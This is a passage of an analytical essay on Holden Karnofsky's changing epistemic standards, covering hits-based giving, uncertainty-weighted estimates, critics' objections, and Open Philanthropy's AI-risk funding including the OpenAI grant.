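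So far, this is a change in the evidence rather than in Karnofsky's standard. In his essay on GiveWell's blog, he valued experts as a guide to arguments he hadn't considered, and people who have never thought about a question can't provide that guidance. But discovering that there were no experts only removed an objection to MIRI's argument, without giving it independent support. It also left the people whose claims needed checking as the closest thing to authorities on them.

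Karnofsky went further in the lessons he drew for the future, saying he would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument is invalid, and more inclined to give weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant effective altruists. He would also need less evidence to conclude that an idea lacked acceptance because nobody had engaged with it. These are changes of standard because they apply to any strange idea he considers next, including one that experts have correctly rejected without saying so publicly.

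### Growing trust in effective altruists

Karnofsky had enjoyed these people's company and their style of argument from the start, and worried that this was a weakness. They had few accomplishments that impressed him, and their arguments seemed to reach very unusual conclusions through simple logic, without much investigation. He tried to become more like people who had achieved a lot, and expected further study to bring his views closer to theirs.

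When Open Philanthropy compared causes, it found that most of those that excited effective altruists, including AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare, were outstanding by its own criteria. Karnofsky also found that leading staff at MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute made little use of Pascal's mugging. They expected to give positive reasons for putting the probability of key scenarios at 1% or 10% or more. He had partly been arguing against a position they did not hold, which was a good reason to listen to them more.

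His other reasons were not fully independent, so together they should count for less. He gave the AI arguments more credit because he trusted the community more, and he named AI risk as one of the biggest reasons for trusting the community. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. The agreement about causes is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because Open Philanthropy shared the effective altruists' basic aim.

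### Less insistence on feedback loops

In 2007 Karnofsky thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable. He believed good ideas came from "feedback loops", in which people repeatedly try something, see how it goes and adjust, or from competition in which the successful ideas spread. On that view, a theory about machines that did not yet exist was a very poor bet. By 2016 he still valued feedback loops and thought effective altruists underrated them, but he no longer considered them necessary.

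He changed his mind largely because of history. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects was a survey of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many there were and how impressive they seemed. Reading more widely, he concluded that Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the US defence research agency DARPA had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, such as equal rights for women and an end to the punishment of homosexual acts. Karnofsky looked for views of Bentham's that now seem badly misguided and found no obvious ones. He was also impressed by thinkers who contributed to several fields, such as Immanuel Kant, who worked on astronomy as well as philosophy.

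An obvious worry is survivorship bias, since people write books about the foundations and thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky replied that several of the great philanthropic successes came from a few of the largest foundations, so those foundations are less likely to be lucky winners among a huge number of funders. Someone who is right in several fields is also less likely to have been lucky. He also searched for famous scientists who were badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found some, but fewer than he expected.

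These replies help only a little. The largest foundations also make a great many grants, and a collection of successes does not show how many of the others failed. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky himself called the case studies "cherry-picked". He still found them persuasive, because one success on the scale of the Green Revolution, which greatly raised harvests in poor countries, would make up for many failures. That is a good argument for taking some risks, but it does not show how often risky grants succeed. Bentham's record has a similar problem, since modern readers judge him by moral views that he helped to spread.

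The examples are also an imperfect match for AI. The Rockefeller Foundation backed the crop breeding behind the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill. Both funders took risks on neglected ideas, but the breeders could measure a harvest and the scientists could test fertility in rabbits. Their success is weaker evidence for plans to control machines that nobody can test yet. Karnofsky himself called his reasons for changing his mind far from conclusive.

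The history made him more interested in a type of argument he had once distrusted, one that is simple and logical and has no clear flaws, but has surprising implications that make many people uncomfortable. He now thought such arguments generally deserved serious attention "until and unless flaws are uncovered". In the essay, he had told readers who wanted to change his mind that it was not enough for an argument to have no explicit flaws.

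The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because giving an idea attention doesn't mean funding it. Karnofsky still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws, and he still wanted thorough vetting before any serious action. He also defended donors with little time who preferred GiveWell's top charities to more speculative work. The essay, too, encouraged people to explore arguments they were not ready to act on. But his starting assumption had changed. He used to expect these arguments to fail on investigation, and now he thought they often represented real advances. The change matters because investigation takes staff time, and an idea that nobody investigates has little chance of becoming robust.

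### Funding projects that will probably fail

In April 2016, a month before the AI decision, Karnofsky set out an approach he called hits-based giving. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and he regarded them as equally promising. Like a venture capitalist, a philanthropist could accept many failures if a few enormous successes made up for them.

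He then listed sensible principles that a funder looking for such successes should not follow, and some that it should. Several seem to contradict the essay.

| | The essay, June 2014 | Hits-based giving, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Often a good guide to arguments nobody has considered | Know it but don't defer to it; worry if no expert agrees with you |
| Conventional wisdom | The stranger the conclusion, the more robust the support it needs | The best bets will often contradict it |
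| Strong evidence | An uncertain argument gets limited weight, whatever it promises | Don't require it, because neglected ideas seldom have it |
| Decision-makers | Combined forecasts tend to beat individual ones | Keep the number small, because compromise rarely produces an exceptional bet |

### A 10% chance and a guess of 10%

The depth of the conflict depends on where the 10% comes from. The essay had contrasted a fair coin's 50% with a best guess of 50%. In its mathematical supplement, Karnofsky called the first risk and the second uncertainty. He argued that an expected value based on a best guess should count for less, even if someone has already lowered the guess to be cautious. A philosophy blogger had welcomed an earlier version of his argument in *error adjusted expected value* (2011). The blogger contrasted a well-established chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth within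 a century with an equal but roughly guessed chance that some frightening future technology will destroy the world.

The supplement offers a simple way to combine several estimates of an action's value. Each estimate e has an uncertainty u, which measures how far the estimate would be likely to move if someone improved the reasoning behind it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, two estimates combine as follows:

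combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose a funder calculates that a grant will prevent 500 deaths on average, while experience with similar grants suggests 100, with an uncertainty of 100. If the calculation is solid, with an uncertainty of 50, the combined estimate is 420. If the calculation is mostly guesswork, with an uncertainty of 1,000, the combined estimate is about 104, so the calculation barely changes what the funder would have expected from experience alone.

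In this formula, u measures uncertainty about the project's expected value, not the chance that the project will fail. A grant with a known 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths will usually achieve nothing, but more research would not change its expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so u is close to zero. If the 10% is a poorly founded guess, the expected value on paper is the same but u is very large.

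This removes the conflict over low odds of success. Karnofsky wrote in the supplement that he did not oppose longshots and had always seen GiveWell as one. He would pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would give nothing to a stranger who merely claimed to offer it. He also thought donors could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success if they knew the people and issues well enough. Hits-based giving was consistent with these views.

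However, the example of the two grants takes the 10% as given, and in practice someone has to estimate it. Strong evidence and expert agreement are two of the usual ways to make an estimate robust, and hits-based giving requires neither. It relies instead on a specialist who knows the field deeply and whom the funder trusts. The essay partly allows for this by saying that people who know a subject well have less reason to defer to others. Whether the conflict disappears in a particular case depends on how much the specialist knows, which outsiders may be unable to judge because Karnofsky did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing.

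Spreading money over many projects does not solve this problem, because it protects a funder against bad luck but not against a mistake shared by all the estimates. Ten independent projects that each have a true 10% chance of success have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. If the same optimistic reasoning lies behind all ten estimates and the true figure for each project is 0.1%, that chance is about 1%.

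### Strange ideas and few decision-makers

The distinction between risk and uncertainty does not resolve the disagreement over conventional wisdom. In the essay on cluster thinking, strangeness counts against an idea. In hits-based giving, it can be a reason to fund one, because a good idea that sounds normal has probably found a funder already. Both can be true, since an odd idea may be less likely to be right but more valuable to fund if it is. But a funder then has to decide which effect is larger, and Karnofsky gave no rule for that.

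The small number of decision-makers conflicts less with cluster thinking. One person can be a cluster thinker, since the "foxes" the essay praises do alone what a group of forecasters would do, but nobody else checks that person's blind spots. Open Philanthropy tried to limit this danger without requiring a consensus. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he and Cari Tuna should be convinced of the merits of half of a programme officer's grants, by value. For another 40%, it was enough that they could imagine being convinced if they knew more. The last 10% went ahead within 24 hours unless they saw a serious problem.

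These rules apply to grants within a cause that Open Philanthropy has already chosen. The essay calls for cluster thinking when choosing between causes. A specialist's enthusiasm cannot settle that choice, because each cause has its own specialists.

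## What critics object to, and Karnofsky's replies

Some critics think that Karnofsky's limit on the weight of uncertain arguments makes donors neglect the largest stakes. Others think he became too easy to persuade, and that his safeguards against bad arguments were weak by the time he funded work on AI. Most criticism of the essay itself appeared in summer 2014 in the comments below it on GiveWell's blog, where Karnofsky answered much of it. Later critics have mostly written about how Open Philanthropy formed its beliefs and spent its money.

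### If the universe were far larger

Robert Wiblin asked readers to compare a charity that makes space colonisation more likely with one that has no effect on colonisation but helps people. At first, everyone believes the universe contains only the solar system. The space charity already gets the top score for possible impact, five out of five, but loses on balance. Then scientists discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so the universe is 10²² times as large as anyone thought. The space charity's score for possible impact can't go above five, so it still loses by about the same margin.

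Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median result but may lower the average one. It fails less often because no single mistake can ruin it. But it gives too little weight to a consideration that matters far more than all the others, and a donor could do the most good in cases where there is one. Suppose a safe choice always does one unit of good, while a speculative choice does 1,000 units one time in 100 and otherwise none. The safe choice is better 99 times out of 100, but the speculative one does ten times as much good on average. Wiblin granted that people who use only sequence thinking can become fanatical, though he knew nobody who used only one style.

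Karnofsky didn't think ignoring the discovery was necessarily a mistake. In an example from the essay's mathematical supplement, someone claims that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. The donor's best guess is that the claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so the expected value is 10⁴⁴ lives. But the donor is so unsure that better reasoning might move the figure to almost anything between zero and 10⁴⁹. An estimate this uncertain gives the donor almost no information about the donation, so the donor should still expect it to achieve roughly what donations usually do. Karnofsky also rejected the conjecture about averages. He had meant his examples of the drinker and the fanatic to show that sequence thinking can lead to plainly irrational acts, not just acts that usually turn out badly.

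Karnofsky's answer works if the whole estimate is close to worthless. But in Wiblin's story the size of the universe is well established, and only the charity's effect on colonisation is in doubt. If the donor also understood that effect well, Karnofsky's rule would let the discovery carry a lot of weight. So he and Wiblin disagree mainly about how often anyone has a robust estimate of such an effect. To counter the neglect of scale, Karnofsky suggested that some people explore problems that seem enormous and try to strengthen the case for them.

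Carl Shulman doubted that the enormous differences between causes were real. He thought they often arose because people compared the best possible outcome for one cause with an ordinary outcome for another. If people made the most ambitious case for each, he argued, the leading causes would not differ by a factor of ten billion. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps, but thought that guesses about things like the indirect effects of bednets could still decide the result. If Shulman is right, donors have less need for the cap but also lose less by using it.

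Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried about smaller decisions too. He wanted a method in which an imaginable way of causing a nuclear meltdown would outweigh arguments on the other side that an act would be weird, rude or against company policy. Karnofsky's clarification that a moderately certain argument can matter a lot partly meets this objection. In the supplement, Karnofsky also endorsed a rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of, even without precise estimates. This rule supports work on AI risk from a second perspective, but it supports work on pandemics in the same way, so it can't show which should come first.

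### Two confident models that disagree

Beckstead's most technical objection was to the supplement's formula, which weights each estimate by 1/u², where u is the uncertainty of the model behind it. He imagined one model that values an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another that values it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives:

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

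The first model gets 100 times the weight of the second, so the answer stays close to 1,000. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, because it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky found the result reasonable. He replied that the first model implies with even greater certainty that the value is nowhere near 10,000, and that the case seems strange because the two models hardly overlap.

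That is a fair defence of the weights but not of the answer, because a value of 1,089 is practically impossible under both models. It differs from the first model's estimate by about nine times that model's uncertainty, and from the second's by about 89 times. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, argued that when two models with low uncertainty give estimates this far apart, one of them is badly wrong, and the right response is to look for the mistake. Karnofsky agreed that doing so could be very useful.

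Beckstead suggested giving each model a probability of being correct and averaging their estimates, weighted by those probabilities. With even odds, the result would be 5,500. Karnofsky accepted this method for cases where exactly one model is true, but he saw his perspectives as overlapping approaches to the same question. Beckstead's method would also remove the cap, since a 1% chance that a model with an estimate of 10²⁰ lives is correct would outweigh everything else.

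The objection shows that the formula can fail when both models are precise. It is weaker against the space charity example, where one estimate is solid and the other is extremely vague. Karnofsky told Cotton-Barratt that he meant the formal model to illustrate his thinking, and that it might never be suitable for making real decisions.

### Medians in place of averages

Cotton-Barratt also found a mistake in the supplement's worked example, which combined three models. It gave medians but called them expected values. The two differ greatly when a model allows a small chance of an enormous result, which raises the expected value a lot but barely affects the median. Karnofsky said that he and Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the example with him, knew about the issue but had neglected to mention it. They had deliberately allowed for very extreme results, so that nobody could say the example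 worked only because it ruled them out. He added a disclaimer in July 2014 and published both sets of figures.

| | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The most optimistic and uncertain model alone | 22,545 | about 156 billion |
| All three models combined | 961 | 5,289 |
| Combined, after making that model much more optimistic and uncertain | 896 | 5,310 |
| Combined, after making a model more robust | 6,569 | 11,674 |

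The averages in this example support Karnofsky's main point, since making the speculative model wilder hardly changes the combined result, while better support for a model changes it a lot. But the point does not hold in general. The example combines models by taking a geometric mean of their probability distributions, and Cotton-Barratt showed that under this method a vague enough model can make extreme results much more likely and so raise the average without limit. Steinhardt explained that the claim was true of the method they had first used, and that they had forgotten to correct the text after changing it. Karnofsky conceded that there were exceptions. Wiblin's conjecture therefore holds in part, because a vague model can still greatly affect the average when extreme results are likely enough.

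### Yudkowsky and "modest epistemology"

More than a decade later, people associated with MIRI made a related complaint about Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected powerful AI too late and had greatly underestimated the chance that it would be disastrous. He thought these beliefs had determined the funding, and he asked for evidence to the contrary from before ChatGPT's release. He did not discuss the 2014 essay.

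He gave two examples. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with biology to estimate a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. In another report, her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of splitting the catastrophe into many necessary steps and multiplying their probabilities until it looked unlikely. That is an objection to a sequence argument. Karnofsky had also warned that one bad estimate can ruin a chain of estimates, although he expected that such errors would usually make a conclusion look too likely. Even if both reports were badly wrong, they are poor evidence against cluster thinking.

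Yudkowsky was also unimpressed that people had publicly allowed a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036, which was close to Karnofsky's forecast. He compared them to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking steamship who announces a 10% chance that it will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. The comparison assumes that anyone could already see the ship sinking. It also leaves out that Karnofsky used his forecast to argue for spending more on AI risk.

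One reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a 2017 exercise with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for human-level AI ranging from 2024 to 2079, and the median of these was 2034. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's account of timelines at Oxford, but these people did not control Open Philanthropy's grants. A commenter who knew more about the grants believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. That would contradict his main claim, though the commenter was giving an impression rather than a count.

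Another commenter saw the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to stop beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear.

In a 2026 argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists of selectively using "modest epistemology", or excessive deference to accepted opinion, to dismiss views they disliked. He said that Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, and people around Open Philanthropy took the attitude that mere arguments about AI have a terrible record, so one should worry only about dangers already visible in the data. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Karnofsky and Amodei had both publicly described the danger in stark terms. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought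 Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders reasonably well but not Open Philanthropy's AI staff, who had spent years thinking about dangers from future systems. Bensinger apologised for lumping these groups together, but still thought that people in and around Open Philanthropy had played down the danger.

This accusation has some support in the essay, where Karnofsky tells readers to demand stronger arguments for stranger conclusions. But his conduct in 2016 counts against the accusation, because he decided that the silence of experts proved little and then made a priority of a danger that nobody could yet observe.

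### Advisers who were also friends

Some critics think Karnofsky's safeguards were too loose and worry that Open Philanthropy listened to an echo chamber, an objection close to Yudkowsky's remark about funders and friends. This objection to its method also bears on an assumption of the essay, because consulting several perspectives helps much less if they share the same mistakes. Karnofsky had acknowledged in the 2014 comments that his simplified model treated perspectives as independent and so exaggerated how much robustness each one added. Suppose three advisers make equally uncertain estimates. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates reduces the uncertainty by about 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only about 7%.

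In his May 2016 post on the timing of transformative AI, Karnofsky described his main technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". All three were early in their careers, and he did not consider them a representative sample of researchers. Amodei and Steinhardt had also discussed how to weigh perspectives with him two years before, when they helped with the supplement, and they were now supplying some of the most important perspectives.

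Karnofsky replied that friendship gave him access to many very detailed technical discussions, which he could join or listen to. He knew of no other group whose discussions were open to him. He considered all three to be at the forefront of their field, and thought it would be a mistake to ignore what he learned from them because they were his friends.

As outside checks, he talked to other AI researchers and drew on his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's review of past AI forecasts. He concluded from the review that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. He discounted researchers' claims somewhat because he expected researchers to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he did not think the past forecasts gave him much reason to discount the claims further. Ideally he would have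 brought together leading researchers from many fields for long discussions and perhaps a structured group forecast, but he thought this might take years, if they agreed at all.

Karnofsky acknowledged that relying too heavily on his three friends risked creating an echo chamber, and he hoped to find more outside views. His other checks were fairly weak: conversations with other researchers showed little more than that his view was not clearly unreasonable, and he had given little weight to the expert surveys, which were more independent. Most of the claimed robustness of his 10% estimate therefore came from one small group.

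### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership instead. It expected most of the benefit to come from influencing an organisation that might matter enormously if transformative AI came early, and from learning about the field. The grant was much larger than its others in AI, and Open Philanthropy justified the size partly by its willingness to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

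Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had consulted them about the grant, and their views were a large part of its reason for considering OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the most suitable partners. Amodei had already helped to assess research proposals in 2015 and to form the 2016 forecast. Because he contributed to the choice of cause, the forecast behind it and the choice of grantee, these judgments can't count as three separate perspectives.

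None of this shows that the judgment was wrong. OpenAI did become extremely important, and Open Philanthropy had also talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it saw the two organisations' different starting assumptions as an advantage of the partnership. But a funder's influence may not make a laboratory safer, and its money may help the laboratory move faster. Bensinger, who wanted more alarm about AI, later called the grant a disaster, so he agrees on this decision with the critics who wanted stricter safeguards.

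Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says the organisation does not rule out such grants because its staff often have strong connections in their fields, and refusing to fund anyone they know would mean giving up some of the best opportunities. Staff must instead tell the people who approve grants about relevant relationships. Open Philanthropy has generally not published these disclosures since August 2017. Internal disclosure is a reasonable check on a junior employee, but a weaker one when the person with the ties runs the organisation. Without publication, outsiders also can't judge whether the perspectives behind a grant were independent.

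### Telling good judgment from rationalisation

Karnofsky had suggested that someone who gives a single weak reason for a view may be combining many perspectives that are hard to put into words. In 2014, Helen Toner pointed out that this looks very similar to rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. She asked how to tell the two apart, in oneself and in others.

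Karnofsky replied that it was often hard to tell whether someone was rationalising, and that he made mistakes in both directions. He usually needed a lot of thought and information to decide, and until then he gave the person's view intermediate weight. Beckstead was at least as worried about rationalising himself as about spotting it in others. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and keep relying on the other nine, so he proposed that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the rest whenever one fails badly. Karnofsky agreed that this was a danger, and thought people could rationalise with sequence thinking too, but that its openness might make the mistake easier for others to catch.

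This is a serious weakness in a method with no fixed weights. A funder can give expert opinion more weight when experts agree and less when they don't, and each choice may look sensible. Records made before a decision offer some protection. Karnofsky wrote in June 2014 that he hoped to make AI a priority if he found that computer scientists had no good reason for inaction, so he didn't invent that test afterwards.

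In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016), then writing as Peter Hurford, found Open Philanthropy's approach plausible but worried that, with poor selection, it might amount to giving at random. He suggested testing it by taking the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good that their greatest successes did, and dividing it by their total spending. If the result roughly matched that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, he would be largely convinced. He offered $1,500 to anyone who answered the question to his satisfaction.

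By March 2017 he had a volunteer and a more careful design. The study would compare five large aid funders that took big risks with five that preferred proven programmes, using four grants from each. Wildeford and a colleague would judge the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. They estimated that this would take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000. In August, Wildeford reported that the project was not feasible in that form, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the rest usually had none from before 2000. He had also warned that nobody may ever know the value of efforts to reduce existential risk, so even a good record for other foundations would not have shown whether Open Philanthropy's spending on AI succeeded.
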